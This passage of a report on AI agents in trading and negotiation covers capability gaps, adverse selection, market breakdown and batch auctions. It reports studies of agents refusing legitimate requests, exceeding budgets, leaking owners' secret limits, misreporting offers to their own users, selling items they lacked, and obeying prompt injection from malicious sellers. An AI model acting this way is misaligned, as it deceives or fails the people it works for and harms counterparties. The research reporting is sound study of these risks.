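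A split of 17 to 11 could easily be due to chance. But with only 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the experiment can't rule out that people had some sense of which agent had served them better. It does show that many of them got worse terms without considering the deals unfair.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues and used only that company's models. Some didn't want to drive a hard bargain, and one asked for an agent that wouldn't seem like "a haggler." The results show that a weaker agent does worse than a stronger one. But the study had no market in which people bargained for themselves, so it doesn't show that people would be better off without the weaker agent.

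### When a better model gets a better deal

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in simulated sales of real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. When six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model bargained with each other, the larger versions got lower prices as buyers and higher prices as sellers.

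The researchers also estimated the cost of having a weaker model than the other side. They started from negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models they tested. Replacing the buyer's copy with a weaker model raised the price by 1–2%, while replacing the seller's lowered it by 7–14%. A seller with a 20% profit margin would lose 70% of the profit if the price fell by 14%, because the seller's costs stay the same.

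In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents negotiated the size and price of a wholesale order, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The buyer got 41.9% of the surplus when both sides used GPT-5-mini, but 37.9% when both used the more capable GPT-5.2. This drop doesn't necessarily contradict the previous paragraph, because the seller's model was upgraded too. The researchers also measured the buyer's share when the two sides used different models.

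| Buyer's model | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

The buyer does better with GPT-5.2, whichever model the seller uses. A buyer with GPT-5-mini gets less than half, so upgrading also makes the split more even. If the seller upgrades first, the buyer's share falls from 41.9% to 35.2%. The buyer can recover 2.7 points by upgrading too, but still gets a smaller share than before either side upgraded.

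General ability predicts the outcome less well when the two models come from different companies. A model can be good at calculating the value of a contract and still concede too much. The same study paired the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 27% as a seller. Gemini opened by demanding most of the surplus, whereas Qwen tended to ask for a modest amount above its costs.

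Patience mattered more than the model's size or maker. The researchers told both agents how much each would lose by waiting. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they were much more patient than the seller, and about 26% when the seller was more patient. A company can choose how patient its agent acts, so a firm with an average model could do better than one with a leading model by giving its agent better instructions.

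### How much the instructions matter

Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

Another experiment found that an agent's results depend heavily on its instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write a strategy for an agent negotiating over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned more if their agents did well. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and depended systematically on who had written the instructions. Using more capable models made little difference.

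Anthropic's participants described their wishes in a short interview, and the experiment compared only those who asked for aggressive negotiation with those who didn't. But the Toyota's buyers and sellers wrote and tested a whole plan, including how to respond to different offers. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to do this well "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. If so, giving everyone the same model would not put them on equal terms.

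### What people gain by delegating

A fair assessment of AI agents has to include the time and effort they save. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on the economics of AI agents, argues that the main potential benefit of agents is to make markets cheaper to use. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts shape how businesses are organized. Agents could do much of this work at very low cost.

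Suppose shops' prices for the same refrigerator are spread evenly between $900 and $1,100. The lowest of n quotes is then, on average,

900 + 200/(n + 1)

dollars. Someone who values the time needed for each quote at $12 does best to stop after three, and expects to pay $950 and spend $36 worth of time. An agent that collects 19 quotes at almost no cost expects to find a price of $910. Even if it then paid 2% more than a stronger agent would, as weak buyers did in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, its owner would be about $58 better off than without it. A poor negotiator can still be worth using if it searches widely.

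Agents can also keep several negotiations going for months without getting tired. People often accept a mediocre offer because they want to get the haggling over with, and an agent removes that disadvantage unless its owner has a deadline.

Some of these savings may disappear once everyone has an agent. Shahidi and colleagues note that online shopping largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, although economists once expected it to. Sellers may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare. Easier searching can also burden others, as when employers receive large numbers of AI-written job applications.

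### Disadvantages that an agent can't remove

Better negotiation doesn't reveal what the other side is hiding. In the problem about buying an oil company, a capable agent would tell its owner not to bid, which avoids the loss but gives up a deal that could have benefited both sides.

Having an equally fast agent doesn't fully protect an investor's limit order either. If four rival agents read a company's filing just as quickly, the investor's agent has only a one-in-five chance of canceling the order before a rival trades against it. That is still better than the chance of an investor who reads the filing without an agent, which would be close to zero.

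In markets for second-hand goods, agents may also face other agents that lie. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which 100 AI agents bought and sold items for their users, and tested five models as traders under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, about 15% of the sales the tested agents agreed to went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than claimed. Instructions to exploit other traders raised this share to 33% and the agents' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. Most of the extra money came from selling items the agents never had, and the AI buyers often failed to catch the fraud.

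Some tricks work only on AI agents, such as prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent will read. In a simulated market built by Microsoft, GPT-4o and two small models sent all their payments to malicious sellers who used prompt injection (InfoQ, 2025). Simpler tactics, such as appeals to authority, also increased payments from the two small models.

### Agents that misread or reveal their owners' limits

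People who bargain for themselves can refuse to pay more than a thing is worth to them. Delegating weakens this protection, because the agent can only estimate what they want. One participant in Anthropic's market ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

Suppose a lamp is worth $50 to someone, but their agent is equally likely to estimate that value at $40 or $60. If the price is $55, the agent buys only when its estimate is too high, and the owner loses $5 on a lamp they would not have bought themselves. Delegation has created adverse selection in a purchase that would otherwise have had none. Searching more items can make this worse, because the item that looks best out of thousands is often one the agent has overvalued. Asking the owner to approve the final choice would prevent many such mistakes.

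The risk depends on how hard it is for people to explain their preferences to their agents. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a home seller, who mainly cares about price and speed, and a home buyer, who may care about schools, noise, light and dozens of other things. Selling a house should therefore be easier for an agent than choosing one.

Agents also break explicit limits. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, one small buyer model exceeded its budget in nearly 12% of cases, while the strongest models did so in 3% or less. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its budget was $500. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions not to. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the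 leading models. Ordinary software could prevent most of these losses by checking each deal against the owner's limit before it becomes final.

It is harder to prevent an agent from revealing its owner's price limit. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an agent asking $15,000 for a used car. The owner would accept $12,000 but has told the agent to keep this secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, the agent says $12,000.

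Li and Shi, one of whom works for a company that sells negotiating agents, tested 13 models for such failures. Nine failed their owners in fewer than a fifth of the tests, but three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing legitimate requests, such as summarizing the owner's own notes. Li and Shi tried special instructions and further training, but every method that made agents better at keeping secrets also made them refuse legitimate requests more often.

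Giving a buyer's agent a larger budget can lead to a worse price. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents got discounts almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Owners can avoid this by giving the agent a lower limit than their real one, but they may then miss some worthwhile deals.

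Owners could also stay involved. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that could consult a simulated user with agents that were given the same preferences in writing. The agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was about half as large when the user contributed only at the start, and it disappeared when the user only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you."

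Only one side had a user, and the largest gains came in games about a single price or the division of $100, so much of the extra money probably came from the other side. The agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games. In one kind of case, an agent told its user that an offer was $52 when it was $48. This behavior was not clearly related to how much the agents earned, so users who checked only the final result would not have noticed it.

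### Agents that serve someone else

An agent may also favor someone other than its user. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, distinguish agents that customers bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop or platform supplies, as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's agent is convenient and may have better data about the goods, but it can steer customers toward products that earn the platform more. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may serve.

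Suppose a platform's agent can recommend a $100 vacuum cleaner that earns the platform $5, or an equally good $110 one that earns it $20. If the agent shows only the second, the customer overpays by $10 without having negotiated badly. A customer who confides in the seller's agent could also reveal their reservation price before bargaining begins.

An independent agent could compare offers across platforms and ignore much of their advertising. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could greatly reduce platforms' current power over their users. Platforms therefore have a reason to keep independent agents out, and Shahidi and colleagues expect that some may require customers to use an agent the platform approves.

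### Who gets the stronger agent

Delegating to an agent can remove disadvantages that come from limited time, patience or arithmetic. The difference in negotiating ability between the two sides then becomes a difference between their agents. Whether this helps people depends on who can get a good agent. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that people may differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can use.

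AI agents could be more equally available than human experts, because the best human negotiator can serve only a few clients, while a company can copy software at almost no cost. Shahidi and colleagues think that competition and advertising could make many agents free. However, if an agent performs better with more computing power, providers may charge more for better results, perhaps by offering a limited free version and a full version for subscribers.

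Businesses would have more reason than their customers to pay for a better agent. If the better agent gains $2.50 per deal and costs $20 more a month, it covers its extra cost after eight deals each month. Someone who buys two things a month would keep the cheaper agent, while a shop that makes thousands of sales would buy the better one. The customer would usually have the weaker agent, even if both sides could easily afford the stronger one.

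The customer might still get a good price if several shops sell the same refrigerator, because even a basic agent can find the cheapest offer. The gap in ability between agents matters most when the goods are unusual or there is only one seller.

### Losses that people don't notice

Customers normally switch away from a bad product, which gives its maker a reason to improve it. Customers with a bad negotiating agent may never find out that a better deal was possible, so they may not switch. Anthropic raises this concern about its own results.

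Its figures also suggest that such losses are hard to spot. Across 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more per item on average, but the gap varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly $9. A person would have to sell about 25 items twice, once with each model, to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and people rarely sell the same thing twice.

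If customers can't tell strong agents from weak ones, the market for agents may develop the same problem as Akerlof's market for used cars. Suppose a strong agent is worth $100 a year to its user and costs $60 to run, while a weak one is worth $40 and costs $10. Customers who think the two are equally common will pay up to $70 for either. At that price, a company earns $10 from a strong agent and $60 from a weak one, so it has a reason to switch to the weak one. Once customers expect this, they will pay no more than $40, and companies can't afford to offer the strong agent.

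Independent tests could help customers tell which agents serve them well. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* measures how much of the available value an agent obtains for its user, as well as whether it completes the task. The four models in its experiments, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost always completed their tasks but often obtained much less value than they could have. A user who checked only whether the purchase went through would have missed this.

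Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for such tests but warn that companies may tune their agents to score well on them. Evidence from real deals would be harder to manipulate. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers could do as Anthropic did, assigning different models at random and comparing the prices they get. The company would learn how much money customers were losing by using its cheaper agent long before the customers could, but it would have little reason to tell them.

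## Withdrawal, market breakdown and separate venues

People who can't match a superior AI agent, even with an agent of their own, can stop trading. According to economic theory, anyone who trades only to profit from better-informed traders should stop. People who trade for other reasons lose something by leaving, and their departure raises costs for those who stay. A middle course is to trade in a separate venue, a market that admits only some kinds of trader or order.

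### The no-trade theorem

Suppose several people already own what suits them, and each then learns something new about the coming harvest. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that if four premises hold, these people won't trade, even though they may now disagree about the price of grain.

1. Earlier trading has already met everyone's needs for cash and insurance, so the only remaining reason to trade is to bet.
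2. Nobody enjoys risk for its own sake.
3. Everyone agrees on how to interpret evidence. If heavy rain is twice as likely before a poor harvest as before a good one, they all accept that ratio.
4. It is common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade. Each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

People who share a prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information, satisfy the third premise. The theorem also covers people who started with different beliefs, provided they have already made all the bets those differences justify.

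The proof is by contradiction. If everyone knew that everyone gained from a trade in certain circumstances, they could have agreed beforehand to make that trade whenever those circumstances arose. That agreement would have left them all better off, so the first premise would have been false.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a $1 bet at even odds between two people, here called Ann and Bob. The outcome of the bet is related to a clue numbered 1 to 5, but each might learn only that the clue is one of two numbers.

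| Clue | How often it occurs | Ann's chance of winning | What Ann learns | What Bob learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

If the clue is 3, Ann and Bob each think they have a two-thirds chance of winning, so they bet if they rely only on their own information. They still bet if they think one step ahead. Ann can see that Bob would want to bet whether the clue was 3 or 4, so his acceptance seems uninformative to her.

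Further reasoning does stop them. When the clue is 5, Ann knows it and refuses. So if Bob has learned "4 or 5" and Ann accepts, the clue must be 4, which gives him only a 25% chance, and he should refuse too. Then if Ann has learned "3 or 4" and Bob accepts, she can conclude that the clue is 3 and that her chance is only 50%. Bob can work this out too. Neither expects to gain, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will refuse.

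If everyone reasoned like this and had no other motive to trade, an AI agent could not profit from knowing more than they do. People would need to know only that the agent was better informed and trading solely for profit, not how it thinks.

### Why people trade anyway

Few people reason this far. In experiments, most people think no more than two steps about what others know, and many buyers ignore what a seller's acceptance implies. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem's assumptions let every trader calculate the market price, which leaves out how prices form.

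People also have good reasons to trade when events change how much they want money now rather than later. Glosten and Milgrom give promotions, unemployment and disability as examples. A retired person who sells shares to pay the bills gains from the sale even at a slightly poor price. According to Glosten and Milgrom, if people did not differ in how much they want money now, the no-trade theorem would apply and market makers would set spreads too wide for anyone to trade.

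The stronger party's motive for trading also affects whether others will trade with it. *Insiders, Outsiders, and Market Breakdowns* (Bhattacharya and Spiegel, 1991) models an insider who trades partly to reduce her own risk and partly to exploit what she knows. Outsiders refuse to trade with her once the motive to exploit her information outweighs the motive to reduce risk. By the same logic, people should be more willing to deal with an AI agent that is reducing a pension fund's risk than with one that trades purely for profit.

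### How withdrawal can close a market

Take the earlier example of a share that is equally likely to be worth $110 or $90. One hundred uninformed people each want to trade one share. Their gains from trading are spread evenly between $0 and $10, so ten of them gain less than $1, ten gain between $1 and $2, and so on. There are also I informed traders, who always know the true value. If nobody leaves, the break-even half-spread in dollars is

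10I / (I + 100)

With 20 informed traders this is $1.67, but someone who gains only $1.50 from trading won't pay it. At a half-spread of h dollars, 10h people leave. The market maker collects h from each person who stays and loses 10 − h to each informed trader, so it breaks even when

(100 − 10h)h = I(10 − h)

Dividing both sides by 10 − h gives h = I/10.

| Informed traders | Half-spread if nobody leaves | Half-spread if people can leave | Uninformed people who stay |
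|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.67 | $2 | 80 |
| 50 | $3.33 | $5 | 50 |
| 100 | $5 | $10 | 0 |

With 100 informed traders, the market disappears. At a half-spread of $5, half of the uninformed people leave. The market maker then has to charge $6.67 to break even, which drives out more of them and raises the break-even half-spread to $7.50. This continues until none of them are left. A market maker loses money at any half-spread below $10, and at $10 nobody gains by trading.

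The informed traders eventually lose their income as well. Together they make $160 when there are 20 of them, $250 when there are 50, and nothing when there are 100. If running an AI agent cost $1 per trade, new agents would stop arriving once there were 90. The market would survive, but with a half-spread of $9 and only ten uninformed people.

The result also depends on how much people need the market. If their gains from trading ranged up to $20 instead of $10, 100 informed traders would produce a half-spread of about $5.86, and 71 people would stay. Markets that serve important needs are therefore harder to destroy, but the people who need them most keep paying the spread.

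### What is lost when hedgers leave

In the example with 50 informed traders, the people who stay pay $250 in half-spreads, which goes to the informed traders. The people who leave give up $125 in gains from trading, which nobody else receives. For instance, a farmer who stops selling grain in advance bears the risk that its price will fall, and may plant less as a result.

A closed market also produces no new information, because informed traders no longer reveal what they know by trading. According to Glosten and Milgrom, the market stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way, such as in an earnings report. Everyone might be better off if the market maker accepted losses on early trades and recovered them later. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that a market maker with some monopoly power, but a limit on its spread, could do this.

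Brunnermeier expects AI to make market breakdowns more likely. He argues that if people can no longer work out from prices what others know, more of them will stay out of the market and it will break down sooner.

People's own agents could speed this up. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *The Market Is the Reward* that adverse selection destroys a market precisely when buyers reason correctly about it, so fully rational agents could thin out some markets. Today's agents may not be that cautious. Some of the markets that Erlei and Meub simulated broke down, but the AI agents generally took part more often than people did in the same setup. The agents' participation rate was close to 100% in many cases, while human sellers took part only 50–60% of the time.

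### Sending private investors' orders elsewhere

Share trading already separates weaker traders from stronger ones. The United States has 16 stock exchanges and more than 30 dark pools (Brogaard, 2024). Brogaard told Congress that the separate treatment of private investors' orders is an important feature of the market. Brokers send most of these orders to wholesalers, trading firms that fill the orders themselves instead of passing them to an exchange. Wholesalers often pay for the orders because private investors are less likely than other traders to know something the wholesaler doesn't.

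In a 2022 speech published by Markets Media, the SEC's chair said that a small group of wholesalers received more than 90% of private investors' orders for immediate execution. Investment Executive reports that the rating agency Moody's found brokers received payments for customers' orders on 27% of US share trading and 51% of options trading in 2025. *Off-Exchange Flow Bifurcation*, a private compilation of trading data, puts just over half of US share volume outside the exchanges in the first half of 2025, with 37.4% of the total going to wholesalers and 12.8% to dark pools.

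Separation raises costs for the people left behind. Suppose 20 informed traders and 100 uninformed people use one exchange, and nobody stops trading whatever the cost. If brokers send 50 of the uninformed people to a wholesaler, the exchange's half-spread rises from $1.67 to

10 × 20 / (20 + 50) = $2.86

If the wholesaler charged its customers nothing, they would save $83.30 in total. The uninformed people still on the exchange would pay $59.50 more, and the informed traders would make $23.80 less, so more than two-thirds of the saving would come from other uninformed people.

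The effect is larger if people can leave. When the 50 people on the exchange have gains spread evenly between $0 and $10, only 30 of them stay. The half-spread settles at $4, twice what it was when all 100 traded together. With 50 informed traders, the exchange would close.

Even the wholesaler's customers may not benefit much, because wholesalers usually base their prices on the exchanges' prices. If a wholesaler charged 10% less than the exchange's half-spread, each customer would pay it $2.57, up from $1.67 when everyone traded in one place. Customers might get some of this back if their broker used the wholesaler's payments to offer free trading.

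Evidence from US markets fits this picture. Global Trading's *Who's More Competitive* reports an SEC study which found that market makers' income from the spread was 72% of their losses from adverse selection on exchanges, and 167% on wholesalers' trades with private investors. (Exchanges pay many traders for posting orders, which can cover a shortfall.) Wholesalers' customers are evidently much safer to trade with, and competition has not passed all the benefit on to them. But the study can't show what spreads would be if everyone traded together. When the SEC proposed making wholesalers compete for these orders, it assumed that the orders would remain separate, so the cost of adverse selection on them would not rise.

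The link between wholesalers' prices and exchange prices may also weaken. The US order protection rule generally prevents trading firms from filling an order at a worse price than one displayed on certain exchanges. The SEC has proposed repealing the rule. Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* reports that Citadel Securities, one of the largest wholesalers, thinks repeal could hurt private investors and public exchanges.

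In Europe, some trading has moved from the continuous market to the closing auction. Chen and colleagues cite a European Central Bank study of large companies' shares on Euronext Amsterdam, which found that traders other than firms trading with their own money did 65% of their volume on the continuous market in 2020 but less than 45% in 2025. The closing auction matches orders at a single price at the end of the day, so being a few microseconds faster is of little use. One possible reason for the move is that these traders want to avoid fast traders. Another is that index funds want the closing price because investors judge them against it.

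### Bookmakers who limit winning customers

Bookmakers often do the reverse of brokers and remove the stronger customers. In 2025 the UK's Gambling Commission collected data on almost 15 million betting accounts. Bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of them, about 4.3%, mostly by limiting stakes (SBC News, 2025). The commission holds that bookmakers may act in their commercial interests. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* reports that almost 60% of the accounts with limited stakes could bet no more than a tenth of what the customer wanted.

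According to the law firm Wiggin, 25.4% of active accounts had made a profit over their lifetime, compared with 46.8% of restricted accounts. These figures imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of the rest, so they clearly don't keep out everyone who wins. More than half of the restricted accounts had not made a profit. Bookmakers may be judging customers by something other than past profit, such as whether they bet just before the odds change.

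Removing informed traders can help everyone else. In the example with 100 uninformed people who never leave, removing 15 of the 20 informed traders would cut the break-even half-spread from $1.67 to $0.48. Whether customers get better prices depends on competition, since a bookmaker could keep the difference. The odds would also reflect less of what the best-informed bettors know.

Polymarket doesn't limit traders who win. Chepkova (2026), in *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*, argues that this attracts professionals who use mathematical models, and that ordinary customers place plenty of orders for them to trade against.

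### Brunnermeier's slow market

Brunnermeier proposes dividing financial markets into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading that AI agents dominate. Less sophisticated traders could then keep trading on their own terms instead of leaving the market. He mainly wants a fallback in case AI trading malfunctions. He compares the arrangement to watertight compartments in a ship, which have drawbacks in normal times but stop one leak from sinking it.

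The fallback would also make it more realistic to switch off AI trading in an emergency. If algorithms supply most of the market's liquidity, a sudden shutdown could leave investors unable to sell and cut off trades that were protecting them from losses. If a slow venue were still running, regulators could let essential trading move there temporarily.

The slow venue might not be able to handle that trading. Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible* quotes Brunnermeier as saying that the venue "might not see much activity" in normal times. The article compares it to the backup trading floor that a London investment bank kept running on old computers all year, although nobody ever used it. Unlike idle computers, people lose skills they don't practice. Brunnermeier wants a human venue partly to preserve those skills, so it needs enough regular trading to keep people in practice. He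 considers it an open question how to divide markets so that the slow venue survives without reducing liquidity too much in normal times.

Slowing down trading also protects people only against traders whose advantage is speed. An AI agent that values companies more accurately than people do could place one simple order a day and still profit. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, matching orders in batches instead of one by one turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 per run into a gain of 9.2. But in six runs where Claude models read the news and formed the traders' beliefs, batching did not protect the slow traders.

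### Keeping AI-assisted traders out

To protect people from counterparties with better judgment, a venue would have to admit traders according to who or what makes their decisions. This is very hard to check, because someone can ask an AI model which share to buy and then enter the order by hand. Private investors increasingly use language models, according to a May 2026 article from the European Central Bank. A rule that admits only private investors therefore no longer keeps AI out, although an ordinary chatbot that everyone can use won't necessarily make its users better informed than the market.

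If informed traders can enter freely, separate venues don't help uninformed traders. Suppose the 100 uninformed people split evenly between two venues and don't leave. The 20 informed traders will go wherever the half-spread is lower until there are ten in each venue, and both half-spreads will be $1.67, the same as in the single market. If the slow venue admits only five informed traders, its half-spread is $0.91 and the other venue's is $2.31. Partial exclusion can therefore help people in the slow venue, again mostly by harming people in the other one.

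Experience with existing venues is not encouraging. High-frequency traders found ways to profit from out-of-date prices in dark pools. According to InGame, skilled bettors get around betting limits by using offshore bookmakers, other people's accounts or several accounts of their own. AI agents could run many small accounts more cheaply than people can.

Limits on order size might work better than trying to detect AI. A private investor who buys $2,000 of shares a month would hardly notice a limit of $5,000, but an informed trader who wanted to buy $1 million would need 200 accounts. The venue would then have to verify that each account belonged to a different person, which is easier than finding out how that person made a decision. The limit would also force pension funds and other large investors to trade elsewhere.

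### Whether people are leaving because of AI

There is no good evidence yet that AI has driven many people out of markets. Prediction markets, where automated traders make much of the profit, have grown rapidly. Pew Research Center reports that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?*, which uses a different count, shows monthly volume rising from $955 million in July 2025 to a peak of $19.06 billion in July 2026 and then falling.

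The fall could have many causes, including fewer events that people want to bet on. Trading can also fall because information has become cheap, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Volume is a poor measure of how many people take part. If half of a market's human customers left and AI agents traded twice as much with each other, volume could still rise.

Heavy losses don't show that people are leaving either. In November 2026, CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* described an analysis that found more than half of accounts had lost money on those elections. Some losers may have left, but others may have stayed because they thought they were unlucky or enjoyed betting enough to accept the losses. Where many people did leave, as in India's options market, regulators had just tightened the rules.

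Some advisers now recommend leaving. Kiplinger's *Stop Betting on Prediction Markets*, published in October 2026, tells the average person to stay out, partly because professional opponents use AI that can analyze bets and trade day and night. A year earlier, its author had only advised caution. The no-trade theorem also implies much the same as staying out for someone who bets purely to make money.

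Researchers could look for withdrawal by counting how many people return to a market each month, instead of how much money is traded. If AI agents were driving people out through adverse selection, spreads would widen after the agents arrived, and the people with the least to gain from trading would leave first. If people were losing interest, their numbers could fall without any increase in market makers' losses to informed traders. The best test would be a platform that admitted AI agents to some of its markets before others, because researchers could then compare how many people stopped trading in markets with and without them.

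## Rules that limit losses to stronger traders and negotiators

Rules can protect people who keep dealing with superior AI agents, but most address only one kind of advantage. A ban on trading with stolen secrets still lets faster agents benefit from their speed, and slowing a market down doesn't stop an agent that values companies more accurately than people do.

### Private information

US law generally lets people trade with someone who knows less than they do. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a financial printer's employee who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents that left the names blank, then bought the targets' shares. The Court held that he had no duty to tell the sellers what he knew. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), it accepted a separate basis for liability, under which a trader commits fraud by using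 confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Liability therefore depends on how the trader got the information, regardless of how large an advantage it gives.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also applies to people who have no such duty, if they know or should know that they hold inside information. But its preamble states that research and estimates based on public data don't in themselves count as inside information.

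Disclosure rules are meant to remove an information advantage before anyone trades on it. Under Regulation FD, a US rule since 2000, a company that deliberately gives important information to analysts or selected investors must publish it at the same time, and one that discloses it by accident must publish it promptly. Investors then get the information together, but an AI agent may understand it in seconds while a private investor needs an hour, so the agent may still have an advantage in speed and interpretation.

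Neither kind of law forbids drawing better conclusions from public facts. The traders who profited when a Netflix executive said "Warner Brothers" instead of "Warner Bros" needed only the market's rules and a public earnings call. A good reason to allow such trades is that banning them would make prices less accurate, since nobody in Grossman and Stiglitz's model pays for research that can't earn a profit. Less accurate prices would also harm people who rely on them without doing research.

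Insider-trading law may work better against AI agents than one might expect, because cases depend heavily on what the trader knew, and an agent's records could show this more reliably than a suspect's memory. Brunnermeier notes that engineers can record a model's inputs even when they can't explain its decisions. The law would be harder to enforce if an AI company learned of a planned takeover from a client's questions and its own trading agent used that knowledge. The company would probably be misusing confidential information, but investigators would have to trace how the data moved within the company.

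### How batch auctions work

A frequent batch auction collects orders for a short time and then matches them all at one price. The Taiwan Stock Exchange handled most trading this way until March 2020, holding an auction every five seconds. In an example from *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021), buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 Taiwan dollars and more at lower prices, while sellers offer 50 shares at 10.00 and more at higher prices. The auction sells 20 shares at 10.00, and unfilled orders carry over to the next auction. If no buyer had offered more than 9.99, nothing would have traded.

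In the earlier example of five equally fast firms, the market maker cancels its old offer in time after only one in five upward jumps. With an auction every tenth of a second, the cancellation almost always arrives in time. If the market maker fails to cancel, its four rivals have to bid against each other, which pushes the price up to the new value. With no losses to snipers, competition among market makers reduces the half-spread in this model from 0.36 cents to zero.

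Batching also helps traders who are slightly slower than their rivals. Suppose news arrives at a random moment, auctions are L seconds apart, and one trader reacts d seconds after another. According to *Libra* (2019), a paper on fair ways to match orders, both traders get into the same auction with probability

(L − d)/L

if d is no greater than L. With auctions every 2 milliseconds, a trader who is 1 millisecond slower gets into the same auction half the time. If chance then decides who gets the trade, the slower trader wins a quarter of the time, instead of never.

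The same formula gives the chance that someone who has left a limit order can cancel it before a faster trader's order goes through.

| Time between auctions | Owner is 1 millisecond slower | Owner is 1 second slower | Owner is 1 hour slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 seconds | nearly 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 6.5 hours (one trading day) | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 85% |

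An auction every five seconds would protect most automated traders but not a person who needs an hour to read a company's filing. A daily auction would usually give that person enough time, but sellers would wait more than three hours on average.

Competition can protect slow readers even if they don't cancel their orders. Suppose an investor has offered to buy a share at $10 and a filing shows that it is worth only $9. On an ordinary exchange, the first AI agent to understand the filing sells to the investor at $10. In a batch auction, two or more agents that understand it will undercut each other until the price is about $9. An agent with no rival could still sell at $10, so batching protects investors from agents with better judgment only when several competing agents share that judgment. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with Claude models, batching failed to protect slow traders, so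 this competition may be weak in practice.

### What happened in Taiwan

Aquilina and colleagues calculated their 17% estimate of the benefit from ending latency arbitrage, rather than measuring it at an exchange that had tried this. They divided the cost of races, 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside them, by an average effective spread of just over 3 basis points. (The effective spread is twice the gap between the price paid and the midpoint of the bid and ask.) The estimate includes what market makers would save but not the downside of waiting for auctions.

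Taiwan offers more direct evidence because it changed systems in the opposite direction, from batch auctions to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared Taiwan's 100 largest stocks with stocks in South Korea, which didn't change systems. After the switch, market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders. Other components of the spread fell, but by less, so total trading costs rose. The effect was strongest in heavily traded stocks. In the least traded third of the sample, the two changes roughly canceled out.

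Other researchers saw more benefit in Taiwan's switch to continuous trading. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports narrower spreads, more stable prices and higher trading volume. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong instead of South Korea, which matters because the switch came on March 23, 2020, near the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with an interest in how exchanges work. The 2026 study by Lee and colleagues also found improvements, but mainly for small and medium-sized companies.

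These results may be consistent with each other. Heavily traded shares have more races, so batching can save their investors more. Thinly traded shares have less racing to prevent, and the delay before prices reflect new information may matter more. Aldridge also describes a study by Twu and Wang of an earlier change in Taiwan, when the exchange cut the time between auctions from 25 seconds to five. Market quality improved overall, but the effects on price accuracy were mixed.

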